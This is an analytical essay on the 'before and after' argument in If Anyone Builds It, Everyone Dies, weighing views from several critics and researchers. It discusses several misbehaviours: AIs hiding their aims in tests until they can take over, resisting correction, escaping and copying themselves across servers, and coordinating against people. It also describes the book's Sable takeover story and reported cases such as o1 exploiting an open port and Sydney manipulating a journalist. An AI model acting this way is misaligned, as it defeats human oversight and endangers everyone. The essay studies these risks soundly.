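# The gap between before and after in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

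## The book and its claim about before and after

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far surpassing people, built with anything like present methods, would wipe out humanity. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the United States and *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in Britain. Much of their case rests on the claim that people have to get the system's aims right while it is still too weak to kill them, and that those aims have to stay right once it is strong enough, in conditions nobody could test beforehand. They call the difference between these two situations "the gap between before and after".

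Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for *Asterisk Magazine*, Clara Collier writes that Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a superintelligence. He soon came to see the project as dangerous and turned the organisation towards preventing the harm. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director a year later and is now president. Collier, a severe critic of the book, still calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety. The institute also helped the companies it now opposes. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write with some regret that MIRI introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major funder, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky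 with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with roughly the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The authors claim that nobody now knows how to make a safe superintelligence, not that making one is impossible. They distinguish hard predictions, such as the year in which someone invents a technology, from easy ones, such as the outcome of building superintelligence soon. They do not say when the danger will arrive. Mowshowitz, who recommends the book, would put a "probably" before "dies".

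The first six chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that an AI would come to have aims of its own, that these would conflict with human survival, and that people would lose the conflict. Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story about an AI named Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and gains control that humans cannot reverse, which leads to human extinction. Chapters 10 and 11 discuss why this is hard to prevent by technical means, and the remaining chapters discuss what governments and readers should do. The book is written for people new to the subject and leaves much of the detailed argument to a free online supplement, which has questions and answers for every chapter.

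### Superintelligence and alignment

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". It defines intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events towards a chosen outcome. A chess program does both very well, but only in chess. People do both across a huge range of subjects, and a superintelligence would do so across the same range and better. The book avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree so much about its meaning, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book is not about the systems of 2025. It discusses OpenAI's o1, but judges it "shallow" in some important way compared with a human twelve-year-old, and adds that this would not stay true forever.

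On the supplement's page for Chapter 10, *A Cursed Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe aligning a superintelligence as the challenge of getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". This is a modest standard, since it doesn't require perfect morality or a settled theory of the good, but they think developers are nowhere near meeting it. Their main worry is that developers cannot reliably give such a system any chosen aim, good or bad, so it matters little who the developers are. They are less worried that a villain will give a superintelligence evil orders or that a careless programmer will word the orders badly.

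### How developers train and test a model

They think so because of how companies make AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called weights, arranged in a repeating mathematical structure. The weights determine the model's output for any given input. At first they are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then train the model on trillions of words of text. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right answer more probable. It then shifts every weight a little in that direction. After months of this, the output is fluent and often expert. Developers then train the model further on a smaller, selected body of material and on people's ratings of its answers, to try to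 make it helpful and honest.

No one writes down how the model should think, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs are "grown, not crafted", which is also the title of Chapter 2. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to refer to itself as MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this case on the supplement's page *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*. They remark that a reader who thinks of AI as ordinary software will suppose that someone must have programmed this, when the builders may well have been pushing the model in some other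 direction without being able to predict the effect.

People who build these systems agree with much of this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his co-founder Chris Olah likes to say that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei adds that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. The supplement's answer to the question *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* is "No". When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had solved this problem, researchers at the leading companies who study the insides of models publicly rejected the claim.

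Developers cannot predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights, so they test it in many situations, record what it does, and train it further where they dislike the result. In a newer method, interpretability, researchers examine the numbers inside the model for signs of what it is computing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind compares its interpretability tools to a microscope and hopes to catch differences between the reasoning a model displays and its internal state. Neither method is easily keeping up with the models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and called for new techniques.

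Chapters 3 and 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that we should expect training to produce an agent with aims that nobody chose. A mind that learns to succeed at difficult tasks learns to act as if it wanted to succeed, much as a chess program defends its queen as if it cared about winning. The book cites a hacking exercise in which o1 had to retrieve files from several servers, one of which the organisers had forgotten to start. Instead of giving up, o1 found an open port, got the server running and finished the task. But what an AI wants need not match what its trainers intended. Evolution led our ancestors to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but contains no energy. By the same logic, the book argues, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

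*IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the arguments for and against the book, adds a laboratory example that parallels the sugar story and that the book leaves out. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it somewhere else, the AI still ran to the end of the level and mostly missed the coin. Its behaviour in training had been equally consistent with aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level, and it had learned the second aim, which the researchers did not intend.

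Collier thinks the phrase "grown, not crafted" supports the argument less than Chapter 2 suggests. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to craft AIs by hand and already concluded that a superintelligence would have alien values, so the conclusion cannot have come from the way models are grown. Growing them from human writing might even help, since the writing is full of human values, and the misbehaviour of chatbots so far, such as flattering users to keep them engaged, has had quite comprehensible causes. This is a fair objection to the claim that an AI's aims will be alien. The argument about before and after requires only that developers cannot tell from the weights what a model would do in a situation they have never put it in. Amodei hardly differs from Yudkowsky and Soares on that point.

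### The definition in Chapter 10

Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", compares aligning a superintelligence with three kinds of engineering that have a record of disaster. Nuclear reactors can run out of control faster than their operators can react, and the margin between a reactor that fizzles and one that explodes is thin. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent who will search for the one case in billions that the designers overlooked. Space probes fail because they are "high and out of reach" once in flight, and engineers often cannot repair faults that ground tests missed. The book calls the gap between before and after "the same curse that makes so many space probes fail".

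If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines the two sides of the gap on page 161. Before, the AI is "not powerful enough to kill us all" and not capable enough "to resist our attempts to change its goals". After, the superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers can test their methods only before, but the methods have to work after, and on the first try. Yudkowsky had already made this demand in 2022, when he wrote of the "first critical try". "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", the book says on the same page. It adds that if somebody has a clever scheme for getting two shots, humanity gets one shot at the scheme. Setting several superintelligences to police one another would be such a scheme, since its real test would also come only once the machines were able to kill everyone.

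Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the central difficulty in the chapter. In the supplement, on a page called *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they describe it as "the fundamental difficulty researchers face in AI". They capitalize Before and After there, though the book has both words in lower case. They also say more plainly that alignment achieved in the first period must "carry over to different conditions" in the second. Experiments on weaker systems, however many and however careful, all take place under the first set of conditions.

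Without the gap, the earlier chapters describe a hard problem of a familiar sort, in which engineers do not fully understand their product and it sometimes does what they did not want. Engineers have often coped with such problems by trial and error. A team that sees its AI run past the coin can scatter coins all over the level and train it again, and the new AI will learn to look for coins. This remedy works only if people survive the failure and the system lets them correct it, and after the gap neither would be true. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, reproduces an outline of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, that lists the single chance as a separate step after those about opaque minds, unintended aims and the pursuit of power. Harms thinks those earlier steps hold whether AI improves quickly or slowly. But if training reliably produced the aims that developers intended,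 having only one attempt would not be a great worry. The book needs both claims, that training does not reliably produce the intended aims and that there is only one attempt, to conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill" and that the whole world should therefore stop developing more powerful AI.

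## What separates "before" from "after"

According to Chapter 10, the AI in the "before" period can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals. An AI might gain these abilities at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge this in a parenthesis in the book's online supplement, where they write that people must align an AI before it is able to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned".

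An AI could resist correction without being able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A commenter there describes a language model that spreads like a computer virus and stays permanently on a great many machines. Getting rid of it would mean searching every computer on Earth with enough memory to run it, yet it might do little harm. An AI could also resist by behaving well whenever its developers train it, so that they never find the goal they would want to change. These systems fit neither half of the book's definition, because they resist correction but would fail if they tried to kill everyone. People couldn't fix such a system, but they would survive it and could use what they learned on the next one.

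*Irretrievability* describes a real case of this from spaceflight. NASA built the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years, to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that the lander could receive nothing, so the engineers couldn't send a fix. They would be equally unable to fix an AI that resisted correction, and unlike the lander, it might keep becoming more capable.

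In the opposite mismatch, an AI could kill everyone while its developers can still change its goals. For example, a model might be able to design a lethal virus and talk a laboratory into making it, while its weights sit on one company's servers, where staff can retrain it whenever they like. By the book's definition, this is already "after". Retraining would help only if the staff noticed the wrong goal before the model acted on it, and its good behaviour so far would give them little reason to look. The situation probably wouldn't last either, since a system able to defeat all of humanity could presumably defeat the staff first. The ability to resist retraining seems more likely to come earlier than the ability to kill everyone, because hiding a goal is much easier than killing eight billion people. In that case, developers would lose the chance to repair a system while they could still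 survive its failures, so the useful part of "before" would be shorter than the name suggests.

### Having a chance and believing in one

Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish before from after by what the AI believes. In the supplement, they write that the AI people can safely test "does not correctly perceive itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone". The AI after the gap does see that option. The definition on page 161 of the book doesn't mention beliefs. Beliefs matter because an AI chooses according to what it thinks it can do, while the result depends on what it really can do. Whether the AI has the option and whether it believes it does can combine in four ways.

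| Could the AI take over? | Does it believe it could? | Can developers test it safely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes, as far as extinction goes, though a failed attempt could still do damage |
| Yes | No | No, because it may discover its chance during the test |
| Yes | Yes | No, because people survive only if it chooses not to try |

In ordinary testing, the AI has no chance of seizing power and knows it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

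An AI that wrongly believed it could take over would be much more informative. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that, "if it reasons correctly", a weaker AI won't estimate that it can kill everyone. One that reasoned badly might try and fail, and people would learn something important from the attempt. Developers could also try to cause this mistake by staging an opportunity, if they can fool the AI.

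The two descriptions by Yudkowsky and Soares conflict over an AI that could take over but hasn't realised it. The wording on page 161 places it in the period after, because an attempt would succeed, while the description based on what the AI perceives places it in the period before. The wording on page 161 is the safer guide, because such an AI would behave in tests just as a harmless one would until it came across, say, a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Its developers might not know that it could take over either. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, warns that people won't necessarily know when they are making the attempt that has to succeed.

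Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Any attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no single system that first gains the ability, only a series of systems, each with better odds than the last. This also makes the word "safely" in the table less clear. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of winning might prefer to wait, but it might try anyway if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a stronger AI that had different aims. People would probably survive such an attempt and learn a great deal from it, but there would be a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die. The end of the "before" period therefore depends partly on how large a chance of extinction one is prepared to call safe.

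### The world's defences

Those odds depend on the opposition as well as on the AI, which is why Clara Collier, answering Max Harms's criticism of her review, calls taking over the world "a two-place function". She thinks it makes no sense to name an IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination. She sees a huge range of ability in which AIs would outdo human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity single-handed. What happened in that range would depend on how people responded, including people with AIs of their own. Her example is biological engineering, on which the book's story relies heavily. The biologists she has spoken to are extremely sceptical that an AI could do what the story describes without many rounds of slow real-world experiments, though she allows that they may be wrong.

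If Collier is right, the same model can be "before" in a well-defended world and "after" in a badly defended one. It can even cross the line without changing, if a government gives it control of an army or if laboratories stop checking orders for dangerous DNA. People can also move the line so that more capable models stay on the "before" side. Carlsmith wants them to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over, by keeping power widely distributed and continually improving defensive technology. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, commenting on *Irretrievability*, lists "hardening the world" among the preparations he expects to lower the risk substantially. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests layers of redundancy and monitoring, and even paying AIs to cooperate, so that one failure would be less likely to end in catastrophe.

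It is uncertain how far defences can go. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of a published scenario about rapid AI progress, includes the proposal that more of the defence should come from making the world less vulnerable. One respondent there agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers, where people have the choice, but adds that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. Yudkowsky worries that defences would hold a superintelligence back without making it harmless. In *Irretrievability* he compares safeguards to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it any lighter, so it falls if they fail.

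Harms tried to settle the matter by defining the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so a company that builds something weaker hasn't built it. Collier replies that of course such an AI could take over the world, and that the open question is whether every misaligned superintelligence could. She is right that this needs an argument, but her point doesn't show that people would never reach the period "after". To avoid it permanently, they would have to keep their defences ahead of every new AI, and once new AIs were capable enough, they would probably need other AIs to do that.

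### One AI or many

Carlsmith takes up this difficulty. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries, and he asks who might have it. The simplest answer is a single AI acting alone. (He counts copies of one model with the same aims as a single AI, but models from different companies as several, even if their aims happen to be alike.) He thinks people have a real chance of preventing a single AI from having this advantage, and that they should try.

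A group of AIs could also have the advantage jointly, if they could coordinate an attempt and it would succeed. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to prevent, because people are likely to use other AIs to defend themselves against any one AI. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent AI that does computer security, and overseeing an assistant whose behaviour nobody understands may take another AI that understands it. If only Agents B, C and D keep Agent A from taking over, all four together may well be strong enough to defeat everyone else. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't strictly follow, since the agents might be unable to communicate without people noticing. Some of the protection might also come from AI tools that are not agents, or from ordinary technology whose workings humans can verify. He still expects some group of AIs to gain a joint advantage eventually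 if development continues unabated.

AIs might take control from humans even without coordinating. In Carlsmith's example, Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across servers in one country, and Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that A exists. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans lose all power without any AI having planned it. If two escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with Agent A before Agent B gets going, but a few days may be too short. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between a world's vulnerability to many escapes in a short period and its vulnerability even to escapes spread over a long period. He thinks the first is harder to avoid. Several AIs might well act at about the same time without any agreement, because a war or natural disaster gave them all an opening or because they saw one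 of them start.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for groups of AIs by referring to a "superintelligence or set of superintelligences". In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky draws the line at the point where the world contains enough machine superintelligence to kill humanity if it tried. "After" therefore describes the world and all its AIs together, so a company that examines only its own model can't tell whether the world is in it. Uncoordinated escapes fit this definition less well, because they could leave humans powerless even if no AI had tried to kill everyone or believed that it could.

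### How often people face the test

The book says that humanity gets only one shot. But surviving the first superintelligence wouldn't end the danger, because, as Carlsmith notes, somebody might then build a more powerful one. A reader discussing the book online suggested thinking of this as a repeated game that people can lose only once. They align one superintelligence, then have to align a smarter one the following year, and so on. Each success gives them time to improve their methods, but the earlier successes don't help if a later system kills everyone.

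Suppose people build ten such systems in succession, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal failure. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one fatal failure is about 40%. In general, if each of n systems has an independent risk p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Kokotajlo makes the same point with worse odds in his comment on *Irretrievability*, where two attempts that each have a one-in-three chance of failure give a total risk above 50%. To keep the total risk for ten systems down to 5%, developers would have to reduce each one's risk to about 0.5%.

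The number of attempts isn't alarming if p is tiny. Carlsmith observes that the first sip from a bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, since the water could be fatally poisoned and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because bottled water is almost never poisoned.

The total risk also depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. If the uncertainty is mostly about one alignment method that works on either all ten systems or none, the total stays at 5%, because a method that works on the first system will work on the rest. If developers instead learn enough from each system to halve the risk from the next, the total is just under 10% for ten systems and never exceeds 10%, however many more they build. Marks, in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, expects the risk at each level of capability to depend heavily on preparation with weaker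 AIs. He and Kokotajlo both think the number of dangerous rounds is finite, because at some point AIs would be able to align their own successors reliably. Another commenter is less hopeful, because the AIs would have to keep building only benevolent successors forever.

The risk could also go up from one system to the next. One commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines people using nuclear weapons to stop a lethal asteroid they saw coming ten years in advance. They then face a similar asteroid with only six months' notice, and later one too big for all the world's nuclear weapons to stop. They would have learned something about deflecting asteroids from the first one, but not how to do it in a hurry or without bombs. The same commenter thinks an attempt can be more or less of a first attempt, depending on how much it resembles all the earlier ones put together. Kokotajlo contrasts the first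 launch of a rocket into orbit with a flight to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the round trip safely. A superintelligence very like the last one would be closer to the capsule flight, while one with a different architecture and different training would be closer to the first launch.

### The gap and the fragility of value

The fragility of value is another reason why alignment that was good enough before might be fatal after, and people often confuse it with the first. It is the claim that even a small error in an AI's values becomes fatal once the AI is powerful enough. Another participant in the online discussion of the book explains it with two models. Each has a utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how much the model wants it. The first model's function is U, the second's is U′, and H is the function that would express what humanity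 wants, if there is one. The first model can't take over the world. Its developers have brought U within a small distance, ε, of H, and the model does a lot of vaguely helpful things in pursuing U. The second model can take over. The alignment methods carry over perfectly, so U′ is also within ε of H, but this model gets rid of humans and rearranges their molecules into something that scores higher on U′.

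The second model can bring about far more outcomes than the first, including some with no people in them, even though its error is no larger.

Whether this ends in disaster depends on how one measures the distance between the two sets of values. Suppose that U′ never differs from H by more than ε for any outcome. The outcome that scores highest on U′ could then score at most 2ε below humanity's best outcome on H, because U′ could be at most ε too high for the first and ε too low for the second. If ε is small, that is not a catastrophe. The example works only if U′ is close to H on average, or for ordinary outcomes, but far from it for some strange outcomes that only a very powerful model could bring about. Nobody can try out those outcomes beforehand, so in practice the fragility of value and the gap are harder to separate than the example suggests.

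They are still different claims. The example assumes that the methods carry over, and the gap is a reason to doubt that. Developers can use trial and error to make ε small for the first model but not for the second, so they don't know beforehand that U′ will be anywhere near H. That would be dangerous even if values were robust enough for people to survive a moderate error, because the error might be large. Conversely, if values are fragile, people could die even if every method carried over perfectly.

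The participant who proposed the two models concluded that the case for AI risk doesn't need the claim about carrying over, because it would be enough that training always leaves some error and that power makes the error fatal. This is a fair point about logic, but the case would then depend entirely on how small an error would kill everyone. With the gap, a pessimist only has to show that developers can't rule out large errors, not that tiny ones are fatal.

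## Why evidence from before is said not to carry over

Developers could rule out large errors in an AI's values if good behaviour in tests showed that it would also behave well once it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think it shows very little, and they explain why in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

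1. People must align an AI before it is able to take over.
2. The outcome depends on what the AI does when it has a real chance of taking over, and nobody can test that safely.
3. This situation differs from every safe test in ways that matter.
4. Nobody has a theory good enough to predict an AI's behaviour across the difference.

Therefore good results before the gap do not justify confidence about what happens after it.

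Anyone who expects AIs to become able to take over will probably accept premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 needs the most defence, since every test differs from the real situation in some way and the difference usually does no harm. The only complete test would be to give the AI a real opportunity to take over and wait, and if the AI took it, nobody could use the result. Premise 4 is necessary because engineers with a strong theory sometimes get things right the first time, in conditions they could not reproduce beforehand. It rests on how little anyone understands about the inside of present models.

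A participant in one online discussion suggests that people call a product "tested" when the remaining differences are unimportant. Car makers crash a few cars and apply the results to the ones they sell, because the cars are near copies. Satellites are harder to test, because engineers can put each part in a vacuum chamber but can't switch off gravity, and they rarely wait four years to see which component wears out. Many satellites fail, though many work the first time. An AI with a real chance of taking over might differ from the tested one as little as a showroom car differs from a crash-tested one, or much more than a satellite in orbit differs from one on the ground.

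### What changes once an AI could win

An AI that can take over has options that no tested AI had. A test might show how an AI ranks answering honestly, cheating on the task and hiding a mistake, but not where it would rank seizing the world's data centres, because it never had that option. Its behaviour could therefore change once it has that option, even if its values stay the same. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, quotes a remark in which Yudkowsky expects training to get some of an AI's values "sorta right" for the situations it covers, but not for what becomes possible later.

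The AI's mind is also likely to change as it grows into a superintelligence. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model deceives someone. To rely on that pattern later, they would have to know that it still meant the same thing in a mind that had learned to think in new ways. The AI that becomes able to take over may also not be the one they studied. If AIs design smarter successors, the insides of those successors may be different again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers can apply what they learn before the gap to a mind after it only by relying on an untested theory of how minds change.

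In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later encounters. Several such shifts happen together here, and dealing with one leaves the others. Developers could freeze a model's weights to keep its mind the same, but it would still gain new options as people gave it access to more of the world. If they instead offered a weak model a fake opportunity to take over, they would learn something about how it responds to such options, but not how a stronger mind would respond.

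### Trying out Bob

The supplement uses Bob, the co-worker being tested as mock dictator of a town, to illustrate the change in options. The worst he can do there is bully the townspeople, but as dictator of the country he could order the army to intimidate the parliament and "oversee" the next election.

Bob's term in the town would reveal little about whether he is honest, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose he is equally likely to be honest or a would-be tyrant. If he is honest, he will behave well. If he is a would-be tyrant, he wants the bigger job, so he will behave well with a probability of 95%. After a spotless term, the probability that he is honest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51%, up from 50%. If only one in five would-be tyrants could restrain himself, it would rise to 83%. The term is informative only to the extent that an honest Bob and a would-be tyrant would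 behave differently, and a clever would-be tyrant would act as an honest Bob would. Sending him to ten more towns would add little if he followed the same plan in all of them.

The townspeople would learn much more from a bad result. If Bob loots the town treasury, he isn't the honest kind. A test like this can disqualify a candidate but can hardly clear one, which partly answers a complaint by Clara Collier. Her review says the book's thesis seems "selectively permeable to evidence", because the book cites the misbehaviour of current AIs but not developers' success in largely bringing it under control. An AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well in tests, while one with good aims has no similar reason to behave badly, so it is fair to give failures more weight. Collier's complaint is stronger for faults that an AI doesn't hide. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in its "Sydney" persona, openly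 tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became furious when it failed. The better behaviour of later chatbots is evidence that developers can correct that sort of fault.

The test could fail even if Bob is sincere in the town, because he might discover what he wants only when he has an army. A sincere Bob would be harder to catch than a hypocrite. He would pass the test every time, and even someone who could read his mind in the town would find no plot. Harms suggests that, similarly, an AI that clearly can't take over may never have thoughts that lead in that direction, because they wouldn't get it anything. The first AI to put much effort into scheming (hiding its aims to pursue them later) could then be the first dangerous one. Harms says this might or might not happen, and he finds it hard to predict whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current models.

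An alignment researcher who joined the online discussion of the book thinks the example leaves out most of Bob's career. Bob would start as an intern, become a manager of other Bobs, and perhaps be a real mayor and govern a province before anyone put him in charge of the country. For the example to work, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. This is a good objection if Bob is hiding his intentions. If he had an independent 5% chance of giving himself away in each job, he would get through twenty jobs undetected only about 36% of the time. The objection is weaker if Bob hasn't yet thought of becoming a tyrant.

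### A machine taken to Australia

Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research group Redwood Research, doubts that a difference in conditions is enough to show that a safety method will fail. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that the conditions in which mistakes kill people differ from those in which they don't. But he thought the two might be alike in the respects that matter, and gave the deliberately trivial example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. In his view, anyone who predicts failure has to explain why this particular change in conditions would cause it. Pointing out that people can't test a method under the conditions in which it has to work isn't enough, because the same is true of any product tested today and used tomorrow.

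He is right about the logic, but his example is persuasive in large part because people have shipped many machines across the Pacific, know that most of them worked, and understand the exceptions. An American hairdryer may burn out on Australia's higher mains voltage, but any electrician could predict that before it was shipped. Nobody has yet taken an AI across the gap, and according to premise 4, nobody has knowledge of AI equivalent to the electrician's.

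Developers could at least gather evidence of how an AI handles smaller changes in its situation. Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, includes this among the minimum requirements for any plan to build a very capable AI. He wants developers to train the AI in a wide variety of environments, including hostile ones, and then test it in entirely new ones that they expect to be difficult and weird, but where they can check the right answer. If the AI fails, they should start again from scratch. An AI that passed many such tests would deserve more trust in unfamiliar situations generally, though none of the tests could safely include a real chance to take over. Harms predicts that the first company to build a very capable AI won't put much effort into this.

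The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a further reason to expect some transfer. An astronomical number of functions would fit any set of training data, and nearly all of them would give crazy or useless outputs on new inputs. Neural networks still do well on new inputs because training favours simple functions that generalise. So even if most of the possible AIs that pass a test are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the one training produces is probably dangerous. But the simple function that training finds can also be the wrong one. The AI that ran to the end of the level and missed the coin had learned a simple rule. The rule "do what the developers want" also leads to the same behaviour in every safe test as "do what the developers want until you can win", so developers couldn't tell from the AI's behaviour in those tests which rule it had learned.

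### The incentive to defect

Another participant in these discussions answers Shlegeris that an AI has an incentive to turn against people mostly when it can confidently take over, whereas a machine on its way to Australia has no incentive to stop working when it arrives. One commenter compares the AI to a satellite with an external switch between "test mode" and "launch mode", which run significantly different software. The engineers are allowed to test the satellite only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode, so they could fix every bug they found and still not know what it would do in orbit. With an AI, the switch would be its own recognition that it had a real opportunity to take over.

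Shlegeris accepts much of this. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that AIs won't act against people once they have the means, just because they haven't done so before. He worries that an AI may be working against its developers, since such an AI will tend to reveal this only when it expects to succeed. If it isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect things to go wrong when it becomes able to take over. He therefore wants developers to make sure beforehand that their AIs aren't working against them, so that reaching that point is less frightening.

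The reply about incentives is strong because the difference it identifies would affect the behaviour developers care about. For an AI with unwanted aims, Bob is a better comparison than the machine. But being able to take over gives an AI an incentive to do so only if it wants something a takeover would get it. An AI that wants what its developers intended has the same reason to behave well before and after the gap. Whether training will produce unwanted aims is a separate question, which can't be answered by pointing to the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in earlier chapters.

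Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would pass the tests 95% of the time while an aligned one would always pass. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 9.5%. Someone who started at 90% would end at about 89.5%. Both should be nearly as worried as they were before the tests, but the argument doesn't show which of them had the better starting point. Shlegeris has more reason than Yudkowsky to start low, since he thinks AIs may well not be working against people by then. Even so, he would need to show that they have no dangerous aims, not just that they aren't plotting, because an AI with dangerous aims may not yet have had any use for plotting.

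### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think failure is likely. In his exchange with Shlegeris, he supposes that two dozen things change when AIs become able to kill everyone. Observant developers notice earlier signs of twelve of these changes. They imagine six more in advance and deliberately reproduce them while it is still safe. Nobody foresees the remaining six. Two-thirds of the solutions that worked before still work after those six changes, but a third fail, and everyone dies. Asked what the changes might be, he mentions AIs becoming smarter than any person and then smarter than humanity, models written by the previous generation of models, and access to things an AI couldn't get during training. Shlegeris replies that he doesn't see why two dozen things would change, because machine learning doesn't normally have many big discontinuities of this kind.

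In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a character called Simplicia asks whether Yudkowsky's reasoning commits a fallacy he has criticised. People can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps that must all go right and giving each a probability that sounds generous. If there are 24 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each step would need a probability of about 99.6%, which few people would dare to give. Programs now paint pictures people enjoy, although someone could have argued in the same way that they never would, because they would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition all right. Those problems weren't independent, and an AI's alignment might likewise survive most of the changes between before and after, or fail, for a single underlying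 reason.

A commenter on the dialogue defends reasoning in stages, since multiplying probabilities is valid if each one takes account of the earlier successes. The commenter thinks people go wrong when they forget to do that or treat optional steps as necessary. The commenter also suggests looking at how developers have handled earlier problems. A team that keeps noticing problems only after they happen is less likely to prevent the next one, while a team that has prevented every problem while the stakes were low has earned a little more confidence. This seems a better guide than counting changes, because it replaces an invented number with something people can observe.

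Yudkowsky's calculation also treats every solution as necessary. Another participant in his exchange with Shlegeris points out that developers could use several monitors, any one of which would be enough to stop the AI. If each of six monitors had an independent one-in-three chance of missing a plot, all six would miss it once in 729 times. But the failures might not be independent, because an AI that learned to think in a way its monitors couldn't follow might get past all of them. Nobody knows how far the failures share a cause, so neither calculation gives a realistic estimate of the risk.

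### Insufficient or nearly worthless

The four premises could support the weak conclusion that evidence from before is insufficient, so even excellent test results would leave an unacceptable risk of extinction. They could also support the strong conclusion that the evidence is nearly worthless and failure is nearly certain. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces objections from several reviewers and a passage by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks Yudkowsky often conflates two similar claims. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures.

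The premises support the weak conclusion well but don't establish the strong one. Even if the evidence were worthless, that alone wouldn't make failure nearly certain. It would leave people as worried as they were before they ran any tests, so a pessimist also has to show that training produces fatal aims nearly every time.

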